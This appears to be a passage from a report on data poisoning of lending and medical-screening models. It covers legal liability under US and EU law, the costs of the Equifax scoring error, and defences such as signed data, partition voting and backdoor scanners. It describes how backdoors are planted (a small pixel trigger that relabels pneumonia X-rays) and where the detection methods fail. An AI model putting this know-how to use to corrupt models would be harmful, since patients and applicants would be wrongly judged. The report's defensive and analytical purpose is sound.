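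The strength of a federal disparate-impact claim now depends heavily on the type of loan. The Fair Housing Act covers home loans but not car loans, credit cards or most other personal loans. In January 2026, the US housing department proposed withdrawing its regulations on disparate impact in housing (HUD, 2026). Nixon Peabody's *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (2026) explains that liability would survive because it rests on the Supreme Court's 2015 decision. A woman refused a mortgage by the care-worker model could therefore still bring a federal disparate-impact claim, but her claim would be much weaker if the same model refused her a car loan.

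The person harmed might have to bring the case herself. Berry (2026) reported in August that the FTC has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims (*FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*).

Some states are moving the other way. In December 2025, New Jersey adopted a disparate-impact rule that covers home lending, and state officials have reportedly said its provisions on automated tools apply to lenders. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block the rule in September 2026 (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The association objects that a claimant could rely on census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants and would not need to show a large gap. It also argues that lenders would have to consider race to avoid liability, which federal law forbids. No judge had ruled when the suit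 was reported. Later that month, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance saying that civil rights protections in lending and health care remain enforceable (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).

Massachusetts has used such powers against an AI lender. In July 2025, its attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student loan company. Earnest's underwriting model used the average default rate at the applicant's college, which the attorney general alleged disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. She also alleged that Earnest had automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status, failed to test its models for unfair effects, and given some people inaccurate reasons for refusal. Earnest agreed to new controls and regular testing but did not admit wrongdoing.

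The allegations against Earnest included a failure to test its model. If another lender said it did not know that a poisoned model was skewing its decisions, it could be admitting to the same failure. However, nobody accused Earnest of using poisoned data, and a settlement does not bind other courts.

### The electrician's case

Suppose the electrician applies for her $10,000 loan in September 2026. The lender bought its training records from a data supplier, and someone has falsified the records of self-employed borrowers. The refusal letter gives "length of employment" as the reason, but self-employment was what lowered her score. She borrows elsewhere and pays $1,200 more in the first year.

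| Party | What it would try to show | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Electrician | The letter gave a false reason and cost her money | The letter, the model's calculation for her application, and the terms of her other loan |
| Lender | The letter was accurate, or the mistake was inadvertent | A saved copy of the model, tests of its explanations, and written procedures from before the refusal |
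| Data supplier | The records were correct when it delivered them | Dated copies of the files and a log of every later change |

She has a good chance of proving the letter was wrong. But the $1,200 is hard to recover, because the lender would have refused her even if the letter had been accurate. She would have to show that the false reason harmed her, for instance by leading her to spend months trying to fix the wrong problem. ECOA also allows punitive damages of up to $10,000 in an individual case, but she would probably have to show that the lender was at least reckless.

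If the letter had correctly given self-employment as the reason, she would probably have no claim, although the false records would have harmed her just as much. The lender could still sue the supplier for breach of contract if the contract promised accurate data and the lender could prove that the records were already false on delivery. Without a copy of the data as originally delivered, neither company could easily prove when the records were changed.

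### Who could be liable for a missed cancer

Patients have stronger claims than borrowers because they suffer physical harm, but they may have to choose among several defendants. In the US, a radiologist must show the skill of a reasonably competent specialist. If a poisoned model labels a scan "clear" and the radiologist misses a tumour that most colleagues would have seen, the poisoning is a weak defence. The radiologist was probably not negligent if most colleagues would also have missed it.

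Legal scholars disagree about how this standard will develop. *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) argues that under current law, doctors are safest from liability when they follow usual practice, whatever an AI system recommends. *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, 2019) expects the law eventually to push doctors towards relying on models that outperform them. It warns that doctors could then lose the skill to notice a model's mistakes. That loss would be more serious if a model had been poisoned to make mistakes in specific cases.

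Lawton and colleagues (2024) warn that clinicians could become "liability sinks", who take the blame for systems they did not design and cannot inspect. Some scholars would put more responsibility on developers or hospitals, and others prefer a fund that compensates patients without proof of fault. A fund would suit poisoning cases because the patient would not need to identify the attacker. But it could weaken the incentive to prevent attacks unless organisations with poor controls paid more into it.

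A hospital is usually liable for its employees' negligence, and many states also recognise negligence by the hospital itself. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that hospitals must maintain safe equipment and enforce adequate rules for patient care. A patient could argue that these duties include controlling who may edit training data and reviewing the cancers a model misses. This claim suits poisoning cases better than a claim against the radiologist, who probably never saw the training data.

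A patient harmed by a poisoned model might sue the developer under product liability law. US law generally holds a manufacturer liable for a manufacturing defect, a departure from the product's intended design, even if the manufacturer took every possible care. The patient could argue that a poisoned model has such a defect. The developer could respond that every copy matches the released version, so any fault lies in the design. Most states judge designs by asking whether a reasonable alternative existed.

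Courts disagree about whether software is a product. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed over the design of Character.AI's chatbot app, which suggests that some courts will treat software as one. Federal law blocks many state claims over medical devices that have passed the strictest form of federal approval, but most AI devices reach the market by an easier route.

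The data supplier is the hardest party to hold liable. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom guide. The court rejected their product liability claim against the publisher because the ideas in a book are not a product. It distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. A file of labelled scans seems more like a chart, since its only purpose is to make a machine work, but that comparison is untested.

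Contracts often determine which company ultimately pays. Suppose a court orders a hospital to pay a patient $2 million, and the hospital's contract with the developer limits the developer's liability to one year's fees, or $200,000. The hospital or its insurer then bears at least $1.8 million, even if the poisoning happened entirely at the developer's site. The limit does not bind the patient, who never signed the contract and can still sue the developer directly.

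Regulators have used consumer law against developers of clinical AI without waiting for an injury. In September 2024, the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises hospital records. The company had advertised fewer than one "severe hallucination" per 100,000 summaries, and the state alleged that this figure was likely inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing, paid no fine and agreed to explain how it calculates such figures. A developer that advertised a model as secure against poisoning without good evidence could face a similar case.

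### Proving that the delay caused the death

Even a patient with a clearly careless defendant may struggle to prove causation. In the earlier estimate, delay raised the share of women dying of breast cancer within ten years from 10% to about 16.5%. Among those who die, the share whose deaths are due to the delay is therefore:

(16.5 − 10) / 16.5 ≈ 39%

In a civil court, a family would usually have to show that the delay more likely than not caused their relative's death. If the statistics were the only evidence, no family could show this, so the hospital could win every case even though the delay caused about 18 deaths among the 270 women.

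Some US states compensate people for a lost chance of survival. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), a Massachusetts doctor failed to investigate signs of stomach cancer when the patient still had a 37.5% chance of survival. The jury valued the full loss at $875,000, and the family received 37.5% of it, or $328,125. The House of Lords rejected a similar claim in the English case *Gregg v Scott* (2005). A doctor's mistake had cut the patient's chance of being cured from 42% to 25%, but he received nothing for the lost chance because he probably would not have been cured anyway.

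The Massachusetts approach would suit victims of poisoning, since an attack may slightly reduce many people's chances of survival. But *Matsuyama* concerned a patient whose chance was already below 50%, and courts might not extend the approach to women who began with a 90% chance.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Products placed on the market before then remain under the 1985 directive. Each member state puts the rules into its own law, so details will vary.

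The new directive explicitly covers software, including AI systems. A patient must show that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but she does not have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider safety-related cybersecurity requirements and a product's ability to keep learning after release.

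The directive largely removes the third-party defence for a defective product. Under Article 13, a manufacturer's liability is not reduced because a third party's act also contributed to the damage. The directive's introduction gives the example of an outsider who exploits a security weakness. The manufacturer can still try to recover money from the attacker, but the patient does not have to wait for that before being compensated.

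This does not make the manufacturer responsible for every attack. If a model was as secure as could reasonably be expected and a hospital employee still corrupted it, the manufacturer could argue that the model was not defective. The patient could reply that people are entitled to expect a cancer detector to detect cancer, whatever happened to its training data. The directive's value to victims of data poisoning will depend largely on how courts settle this question.

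The rules on evidence also help patients. If a claimant shows that her case is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. A court must presume that a product was defective in any of these situations:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose evidence the court has ordered.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

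A court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. They matter in poisoning cases because the developer often holds the training records, and a patient has no other way to see them.

Manufacturers can escape liability if the defect probably did not exist when they released the product, unless it came from a software update under their control. A developer that retrains its model on poisoned data therefore cannot defend itself by showing that the model was sound when first sold. In many member states, manufacturers can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. An undetectable backdoor might fit this defence unusually well, because a proof would show that no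 practical test could have found it.

A hospital can become liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control. Retraining a purchased model on the hospital's own scans might count as such a modification, particularly if it changed the model's performance in ways the maker had not planned for. If the hospital's own records were poisoned, it could then lose its best argument, that it only used someone else's product.

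### Refused loans in the EU

The new directive does not help the electrician, because it does not cover a refused loan even if the lender's software is clearly defective. It provides compensation for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), certain property damage and the loss of data not used professionally. Its introduction explicitly excludes claims based solely on purely financial loss or discrimination.

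A self-employed loan applicant would have to rely on national law or the GDPR. In the SCHUFA case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under the GDPR if a lender relies heavily on the score. In 2025, the court added that people can ask for an understandable explanation of how such a decision used their data. That explanation would help the applicant discover that her self-employment had counted against her.

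The GDPR also limits the third-party defence. Hackers stole data on millions of people from Bulgaria's tax agency in 2019. In a resulting case, the Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that an organisation does not escape liability just because outsiders committed the breach. To escape liability, it must prove that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage.

The electrician would first need to show that the lender had broken the GDPR. Her own details were correct, but she could argue that the 12% risk estimate is inaccurate personal data about her. The lender would answer that a reasonable estimate can still turn out to be wrong. The European Commission proposed a directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

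### One missed cancer under US and EU law

Suppose a woman in the affected screening group has a scan in 2027. The poisoned model labels the scan clear, the radiologist agrees, and another hospital finds the tumour 18 months later. With prompt treatment, she would have had an 80% chance of surviving ten years, but the delay reduces that chance to 55%. She dies, and her family sues.

The delay raised her chance of death from 20% to 45%, so the probability that it caused her death is 25/45, or about 56%, which just meets the usual civil standard of "more likely than not". But the family must also show that poisoning caused the model to miss the tumour. In this group, a sound model misses 3 cancers in 30 and the poisoned one misses 12, so poisoning accounts for 9 of the 12 misses, or 75%. The defendants would certainly point out that multiplying the two probabilities gives only 42%, but courts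 normally consider each step separately.

The family could improve its case by having an expert retrain the model without the false records and rerun the original scan. If the retrained model flags the tumour, the probability that the false records caused the miss rises from 75% to close to certainty.

| Party | What it would try to show | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Family | A sound model would have flagged the tumour, and earlier treatment would probably have saved her | The original scan, both versions of the model, and a cancer specialist's opinion |
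| Radiologist | A competent colleague would also have missed it | Independent readings by specialists who do not know the outcome |
| Hospital | It chose and monitored the model with care | Results by group, reviews of missed cancers, and records of who could edit data |
| Developer | The model was sound when it left the developer's control | The released version, its training records, and a log of later changes |
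| Data supplier | The labels were correct on delivery | Signed copies of the files and the original biopsy results |

In the United States, the family would probably sue the radiologist, the hospital and the developer together, since it cannot know at first which was at fault. Each would have reason to blame the others as well as the attacker. If the hospital had never checked results by patient group, the family's strongest claim would probably be against the hospital.

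In the EU, the family could claim against the developer without proving that it was careless. If the developer had deleted the old version of the model and could not comply with an order to disclose it, the court would presume a defect. The family might still need evidence that the tumour was visible in the original scan, because if no sound model could have detected the cancer, the defect did not cause her death.

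## How legal claims, repair costs and lost trust add up

Courts and regulators published how many people the 2022 Equifax coding error affected and how much money was paid, so the case is useful for estimating what a poisoned credit model might cost, even though the error was not poisoning.

According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025), Equifax put test code into a live scoring server on 17 March. The code calculated some details of a borrower's history from a fixed date instead of the current one, which caused scoring formulas such as FICO's to produce wrong scores. The credit reports did not change, so a borrower who checked hers would have found nothing to dispute. Equifax also sold some of the wrong details to other firms, whose own scores may have been wrong as a result.

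### How many scores changed

Fannie Mae (2022), which buys mortgages from lenders, told them that the fault might have affected about 12% of the scores based on Equifax data in that period. Most of the changes were small. The best counts of people affected come from Equifax (2022), the CFPB, and the class action described in Orrick's *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026).

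| What changed | People | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Any difference in a score or underlying detail | About 4 million | Orrick |
| Score fell by 10 points or more | Over 600,000 | CFPB |
| Score moved by 25 points or more, up or down | Fewer than 300,000 | Equifax |
| Score fell by 25 points or more | 139,000 | CFPB |

The last two rows suggest that up to about 160,000 people had scores at least 25 points too high. Some lenders therefore took on more risk than they realised.

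None of these figures shows how many people a lender refused or overcharged. The CFPB thought thousands might have received worse terms. Equifax said only a small number might have received a different decision, but it stood to benefit from a low estimate.

### When people found out

Equifax began investigating the fault on 22 March and fully fixed it on 8 April, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance* (2024), a settlement filed in court. Equifax first told lenders around 20 May. A week later, the trade publication National Mortgage Professional reported the problem in *Equifax Telling Lenders Of Potential Errors In Credit Scores* (2022), citing a source who said that Equifax was not notifying consumers.

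Most of the public learned of the errors only on 2 August, when the Wall Street Journal reported them and Equifax published a statement. CNN Business' *Equifax issued wrong credit scores for millions of consumers* (2022) reports that the company declined to comment when reporters asked how people could learn whether they were affected. Two senators and a representative criticised the delays in a letter that week, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Warren, Warner, Krishnamoorthi Blast Equifax, Demand Answers* (2022).

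If the errors occurred at a steady rate, about three-quarters of the affected people got a wrong score after Equifax had started investigating. With an early warning, lenders could have relied on the other two bureaus for a few weeks, although Equifax may not have known at first how serious the fault was. After 8 April, the delay produced no new wrong scores, but it made the old ones harder to put right. A borrower went on paying too much interest, and a refused homebuyer might have lost the house.

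Staying silent about a poisoned model that is still in use also harms more people. The 20 screening programmes in the earlier example would miss 15 extra cancers for every month the hospitals stayed silent.

### What Equifax paid

Equifax denied wrongdoing in its settlements with Pennsylvania and the class action plaintiffs, the only two that dealt solely with this fault and have public terms. New York's attorney general also settled with Equifax over the fault, according to National Mortgage News' *Equifax settles complaint of coding error impacting scores*.

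| Payment | Amount | For the scoring fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania, 2024 | $485,000 | Yes |
| New York, 2025 | $725,000 | Yes |
| Class action, 2026 | $100 million | Yes |
| CFPB penalty, 2025 | $15 million | Partly |
| Amount set aside in 2025 for separate lawsuits | $30 million | No |

The first three add up to $101.2 million. The $15 million CFPB penalty was mostly for mishandling consumers' disputes, and it also covered a second coding error, which duplicated disputed debts in 46,400 files. The agency did not divide the penalty between these failures, so counting all of it as a cost of the scoring fault overstates that cost. But the total leaves out Equifax's legal fees and its refunds to lenders.

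The class action cost far more than the state settlements because the Fair Credit Reporting Act lets each person claim between $100 and $1,000 for a wilful violation without proving any loss. For 4 million people, that is $400 million to $4 billion. Equifax argued that such an award would be unconstitutional, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). *FCRA Class Action Survives Equifax's Motion To Dismiss* (Maatman, Riley and McCormack, 2023) explains that the judge had already struck out the negligence claim because the claimants could not identify a duty of care that Equifax owed them.

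This makes the $100 million a limited guide to the legal claims that could follow poisoning. The Act's accuracy rule does not normally cover a lender's own model, so a lender whose model misjudged just as many people could face much smaller claims.

The court gave the settlement preliminary approval in August 2026, and the final hearing is on 22 January 2027, according to Gibbs Mura's *Landmark $100 Million Settlement Reached in Equifax Credit Score Misreporting Class Action*. The fund averages $25 per person before legal fees, but only people who file a valid claim will share it. If fees and costs took a third of the fund and one person in ten claimed, each would get about $167, whether they had lost a mortgage or had been given a score that was too high.

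### The review that helped both sides

In a 2022 look-back review, Equifax compared the scores it had sent out with simulated scores from the corrected code. The *Class Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026) uses the differences the review found to define the class of people who can claim, and the CFPB relied on the same review as evidence of harm. Without it, claimants would have had to work out what their scores should have been.

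The review also made repairs possible. Equifax offered to reimburse lenders and insurers that corrected their customers' rates, and dozens did so, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Henry Obtains $485,000 from Equifax* (2024). Fannie Mae told lenders in a letter, *Equifax Coding Issue* (2022), that the corrected scores would determine the price adjustments on affected mortgages. But lenders did not have to reconsider their approvals or buy back loans because of this fault alone, which avoided a much larger disruption to the mortgage market.

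These repairs went only to people who had a loan or an insurance policy. Neither scheme gave refused applicants anything, because they had no interest rate to correct. This gap would be more serious if the lender's model were poisoned as in the earlier example, where wrongful refusals cost more than bad loans.

### The cost of stopping

That lender makes 60,000 loans a year and would earn about $800 on each. If it stopped lending for a month while it investigated, it could lose up to $4 million in profit. The poisoned model costs the lender and its applicants about $410,000 a month, so a complete halt would do more financial damage than the fault. Going back to an older model, or having staff review applications from the affected groups, would be much cheaper. A manager who thinks a complete halt is the only choice has a strong reason not to look for a problem.

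The same is true of screening. A programme that normally finds 270 cancers a year would delay about 22 diagnoses if it closed for a month. Leaving the poisoned model running would add less than one missed cancer, though a patient whose cancer was missed might wait a year or more for a diagnosis. A hospital with enough radiologists to read the scans without the model can avoid this choice.

### Measuring lost reputation

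Equifax's shares fell 2.1% to $206.31 on 2 August 2022 (Singhal, 2022, *Equifax provided inaccurate credit scores for millions of consumers seeking loans*). They were down nearly 5% shortly after trading opened the next day. Equifax had about 122 million shares, so the first day's fall cut its market value by roughly $540 million, more than five times the later class settlement.

The whole difference can't be attributed to lost reputation, because shares often move by 2% in a day for no clear reason and lenders had known about the fault since May. After Equifax disclosed in 2017 that hackers had stolen data on nearly 150 million people, its shares fell by almost 14% the next day and by about a third in just over a week. Investors seem to have considered the scoring fault much less serious than the data theft.

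Economists try to isolate reputation by comparing a firm's share price with what the wider market would predict, then subtracting the direct costs:

reputational loss = unexpected fall in market value − fines and compensation

In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017) compared reputational losses with fines for firms that British financial regulators had penalised. The reputational loss was nearly nine times the fine on average. Firms suffered this loss when their misconduct harmed customers or investors, but not when it harmed third parties.

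That distinction matters for credit because the people affected are often not the firm's customers. Equifax's customers are mainly lenders, and the people it scores cannot move their files to another company. A refused applicant is not the lender's customer either. If the British pattern holds, a poisoned model that mainly refused good applicants would have little effect on a lender's reputation, while one that overcharged existing borrowers could damage it badly. Hospitals may have more to lose because patients can sometimes choose another one, but many hospitals have no share price from which to measure the loss.

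Investors may forgive the victim of an attack more readily than a firm that broke the rules, but not always. *Risk Management, Firm Reputation, and the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms* (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, 2021) found that shareholders lost roughly 1% over three days when attackers took people's financial information. Even this finding is only a loose guide to poisoning, because the public understands data theft more easily than a distorted model.

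### Trust in the next model

If a hospital replaces a poisoned model with a sound one, its doctors may ignore the replacement. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) tested a similar reaction in *Algorithm Aversion*. Participants forecast outcomes, such as how well business students would do, and chose whether to rely on their own judgement or on a statistical model. Those who had seen the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat a human forecaster.

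The participants were not doctors, and only small bonuses were at stake. The same reaction in a hospital could do much more harm. In the lung pathology trial described earlier, the AI's help corrected 477 diagnoses and introduced 12 errors. If distrust had made the trial's readers disregard half of that help, they would have left about 240 errors uncorrected and avoided six new ones.

There is less evidence about patients. The lower attendance after false alarms in breast screening shows that a wrong result can discourage people from returning, but those results did not come from a failed AI system. QRISK2 is a more hopeful example. English GPs still use its successor, QRISK3, so one supplier's error did not end the use of risk calculators. But the QRISK2 formula was sound, and doctors might be harder to reassure about a model that had learned false medical patterns.

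### Who ends up paying

In its report for the second quarter of 2026, Equifax (2026) recorded the $100 million settlement and the $60 million it expected to recover from insurance. The remaining $40 million was about 2.4% of that quarter's revenue. Chief executive Mark Begor was roughly right about the company's finances when he told investors in June 2022 that the impact would be "quite small, not something that is meaningful to Equifax".

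The CFPB's order bars Equifax from recovering the $15 million penalty from an insurer or using it to reduce any compensation owed to consumers.

Contracts can also shift costs between companies. Equifax reports that many of its commercial contracts include indemnities, or promises to cover another party's losses, and that these usually bind both sides. A lender might therefore have to compensate a credit bureau for false records the lender supplied, and the bureau might have to compensate a lender for wrong scores.

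Suppose a poisoned model costs a lender $10 million. The vendor's indemnity is capped at $2 million, and the lender's insurer pays $5 million of the rest, so the lender bears $3 million. If the policy excludes losses caused by AI, the lender bears $8 million. The vendor may also be unable to pay the full $2 million. If 50 lenders bought the same model and each claimed $2 million, the vendor would owe $100 million. A vendor with $30 million could pay each of them only $600,000.

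Some insurers are preparing to exclude AI-related claims from their policies. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies with such exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions yet. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

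The effect of an AI exclusion depends on its wording. Verisk's exclusions are for general liability policies, which mainly cover injury and property damage. They could matter for a chatbot that gives patients dangerous advice, but probably not for a model that only estimates default risk. Hospitals also tend to insure treatment errors under separate malpractice policies. WR Berkley's proposed wording is much broader and would exclude claims involving any use of AI from policies for company directors and professional mistakes. These filings show what insurers want to be able to exclude, but not how many lenders or hospitals have lost cover.

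### Care or silence

The usual argument for liability is that it makes organisations careful. A $100 million bill for a three-week fault gives a company good reason to test code before using it, and Equifax promised Pennsylvania that it would review changes likely to affect scores. It is harder to show that the lawsuits made the company safer, because the $3 billion technology overhaul Equifax points to was already under way when the fault occurred.

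Liability can also make silence attractive. An organisation that cares only about money will disclose a fault if:

cost of disclosing now < chance of discovery × cost if discovered later

If disclosure costs $20 million and outsiders have a 25% chance of finding the fault, disclosure saves money only if later discovery would cost more than $80 million. If the chance is 5%, that threshold rises to $400 million. Equifax was unlikely to be able to hide its error, because thousands of lenders held the wrong scores. Poisoning can look like ordinary drift, so the chance of discovery may be low.

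Evidence from medicine suggests that admitting errors can sometimes save money. The University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about its errors and offering compensation when it was at fault. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) reports that new claims fell from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient visits, and lawsuits from 2.1 to 0.75. The study covered one health system and had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were falling elsewhere in Michigan for part of that time.

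Studdert, Mello and colleagues (2007) argued in *Disclosure of Medical Injury to Patients* that telling all injured patients about medical mistakes could produce more new claims than it prevents. Most injured patients never sue, often because they do not know that anyone made a mistake.

Poisoning fits this second argument better. Through a look-back review, people would learn of missed cancers or wrongful loan refusals they had never suspected, and they would have the evidence to bring claims. Some hospitals and lenders would therefore be right to expect disclosure to cost them more than silence. That is a good reason for the law to require notification and to penalise delay more heavily than the original fault.

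## What to check before deployment

A lender or hospital that finds a poisoned model before using it will not have to compensate victims or reopen decisions. No single check reliably detects a poisoned model, so the organisation needs several and needs to know how far to trust each one.

An assurance case is a written, structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers write similar arguments for railways and nuclear plants. The main claim here would be that the model is acceptably safe for its stated use despite possible data corruption.

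The organisation should define acceptable performance before it sees any results, because staff could otherwise decide that a disappointing result is good enough. A hospital might require a sensitivity above 80% in every large group of patients. A lender might reject a model that overestimates any large group's default risk by more than two percentage points.

The main claim then divides into four smaller ones.

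| Claim | Evidence | What it rules out | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Data sources:** nobody could have slipped in many false records | Provenance records, signed data versions, caps on each contributor | Unnoticed changes after signing; one source dominating a group | Records that were false before signing; sources working together |
| **Training:** a few bad records could not have changed many decisions | Partition voting, backdoor scans | Decisions that a guaranteed number of bad records could reverse; simple visible triggers | More bad records than the guarantee covers; an unfamiliar kind of trigger |
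| **Testing:** the model meets the limit in every large group | A verified test set, results by group, a comparison model | Large failures in the groups tested | False test labels; a group or trigger that nobody tested |
| **Use:** the remaining errors will do limited harm | A silent trial, limits on what the model may decide alone | Faults in the link to live records; extreme outputs that nobody reviews | New kinds of patient or customer; staff who approve everything |

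These claims protect the organisation best when a different person is responsible for the evidence behind each one. Suppose an attack has a 30% chance of getting past the data source checks, 50% for the training checks and 20% for the testing checks. If these chances are independent, it has a 3% chance of getting past all three. But a dishonest analyst who both signs the data and prepares the test set has to get past only the training checks, and has a 50% chance of succeeding.

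### Signed records

Provenance is the record of where each piece of data came from, who changed it and when. For a loan record, it includes the firm that reported the loan, the date the record arrived and the name of anyone who later edited it. An attacker who can edit the loan record may be able to edit its provenance too, so the lender also needs a way to detect changes to the provenance.

The usual way to detect changes to approved data is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single digit in the file changes the fingerprint. Whoever approves the data signs the fingerprint with a private key, and the lender recalculates the fingerprint just before training and compares the two.

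In the electrician's case, an attacker changed 80 repaid loans to defaults. If the lender had signed the data before the change, the fingerprints would no longer match. The lender could compare the two versions to find exactly those 80 loans, then look up whether the borrowers had paid. But if the attacker had changed the data before it was signed, the fingerprints would still match, so suppliers should sign their files before sending them.

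NIST's 2025 report on attacks against machine learning describes using hashes to check public datasets. The publisher posts the hashes, and anyone who downloads the data checks it against them. This shows whether someone has swapped the contents of a web page since the publisher listed it, but it can't detect pages that were false from the start, such as the bixonimania papers.

Signatures also don't stop people who have permission to make changes, including most of the insiders in Abtahi's scenarios. A hospital could require a second person to approve any change to a label that a model will learn from, so an insider would need an accomplice. Requiring approval for changes to every medical record would be unworkable because staff correct records all day.

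### Capping each contributor

A developer can also limit how much of the training data comes from any one source. In the warfarin consortium that Müller and colleagues studied, a typical contributor could have corrupted only about 2% of the records.

Capping each source's share of the whole dataset can still leave a small group exposed. Suppose a lender has 100,000 loan records, 5,000 of them for self-employed borrowers, and lets no source supply more than 2% of the total. One source could still supply 2,000 of the self-employed borrowers' records, 40% of that group, and mark them all as defaults.

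The cap should therefore apply to each outcome within each group. If self-employed borrowers include 200 genuine defaults and no source may supply more than 5% of the group's defaults, a dishonest source can add about ten false defaults. That would raise the group's apparent default rate only from 4% to 4.2%.

The cap may force a lender to discard good data. A bank that specialises in self-employed customers probably has the best records on them, and the cap would exclude most of those records. The cap also fails if an attacker controls several apparently separate sources, or if honest sources all copy the same false entry from a credit bureau.

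### Partition voting

Some training methods come with a mathematical guarantee that a limited number of bad records cannot change a decision. Researchers call these certified defences. TRIM's guarantee covers the average error on most of the honest records, whereas partition voting covers individual decisions. It works as follows:

1. Divide the training records into separate parts, using a fixed rule such as the loan's identification number.
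2. Train one model on each part, with no sharing between them.
3. Give each new case to all the models and take the majority decision.

One bad record belongs to only one part, so it can corrupt only one model and change only one vote. Changing a vote takes one from the winner and gives one to the loser, so it narrows the gap by two. With two possible decisions, this gives:

number of bad records the decision can withstand = (winning votes − losing votes − 1) / 2, rounded down

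Suppose a lender trains 101 models and the electrician's application gets 78 votes to approve and 23 to refuse. The formula gives (78 − 23 − 1) / 2 = 27. If an attacker corrupts 27 models, the vote is still 51 to 50 in her favour, but corrupting a 28th could reverse it.

| Votes to approve | Votes to refuse | Bad records the approval can withstand |
|---|---|---|
| 78 | 23 | 27 |
| 55 | 46 | 4 |
| 51 | 50 | 0 |

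The guarantee holds however cleverly the attacker designs the records, and it covers added, deleted and altered records. It also covers hidden triggers, because a model trained on an unpoisoned part of the data never learns to respond to them. But it would not have protected the electrician from an attacker who changed 80 loans, and it is weakest for applicants near the cutoff, whose decisions are easiest to change by any method.

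A guaranteed decision can also be wrong. If all 101 models refuse a good applicant because the honest data contain too few people like her, the formula still gives a guarantee against 50 bad records. Developers should therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test cases where the vote is correct and guaranteed against a stated number of bad records.

The main drawback of partition voting is that each model learns from very little data. With 100,000 loans and 101 models, each model is trained on about 990 loans. If 1,000 of the loans went to self-employed borrowers and 40 of those defaulted, a typical model's training data would include about ten self-employed borrowers, and most models would have no examples of one defaulting. Partition voting therefore works worst for small groups, which are also the easiest targets for poisoning.

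Image experiments show how much accuracy this method can lose. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten categories. With 50 models, the vote was right about 70% of the time, while ordinary networks of that period exceeded 90%. For half of the test images, the vote was correct and guaranteed to stay correct with up to nine bad training images. For handwritten digits, which a model can learn from far fewer examples, the guarantee covered over 500 bad training images.

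In *Lethal Dose Conjecture*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) later roughly doubled the CIFAR-10 guarantee, to about 18 images, by using training methods that need less data. That is still far below the 250 images in Abtahi's lung cancer scenario. A hospital would give up a lot of accuracy for a guarantee that such an attack could exceed.

The loss of accuracy may be smaller for loan data, which fit in a table and suit simple models. A related form of voting helped every model that Calzavara and colleagues poisoned, but only one recovered almost fully.

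The method is more attractive when each part holds all the data from one contributor. Suppose 21 hospitals each train a model on their own scans, and 16 of the 21 models flag a new scan. The formula gives (16 − 5 − 1) / 2 = 5, so the scan would still be flagged even if five hospitals' data were entirely false. The hospitals would also not have to pool their patient records. But a small hospital may have too few cancers to train a useful model, and a false label from a supplier that all 21 use would corrupt every vote.

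### Backdoor scanners on chest X-rays

A backdoor scanner checks a trained model for signs that it has learned a trigger. Tests on medical images are scarce, so *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026) is useful despite its small scale.

The main test used 4,708 chest X-rays, shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels and labelled "pneumonia" or "normal". Tamang added a white 3-by-3-pixel square to some of the pneumonia images and relabelled them "normal". When 1% of the training set, about 47 images, was altered this way, the model classified 98.9% of marked pneumonia images as normal, while its accuracy on unmarked images stayed at about 87%.

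Tamang tried two established scanners. Both examine the network's internal activity for each training image:

- **Activation clustering** splits the images with the same label into two clusters. If one is much smaller, it may contain the poisoned images, because the network is responding to the mark instead of the lungs.
- **Spectral analysis** finds the direction in which that activity varies most within a label, and ranks images by how far they lie along it.

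Clustering detected an average of at least 99.5% of the poisoned X-rays at every poisoning rate, and it raised no false alarms in five runs on clean data. Spectral analysis was weaker. In one run with 5% poisoning, its list of top suspects was as long as the true number of poisoned images, but only 31% of the images on it were poisoned.

Combining the scanners did not clearly help. In the same run, clustering alone found all 235 poisoned images, but both scanners flagged only 145 of them because the spectral scan ranked the rest too low. Tamang also built a combined score that ranked images better than spectral analysis alone, but did not show that it was better than clustering.

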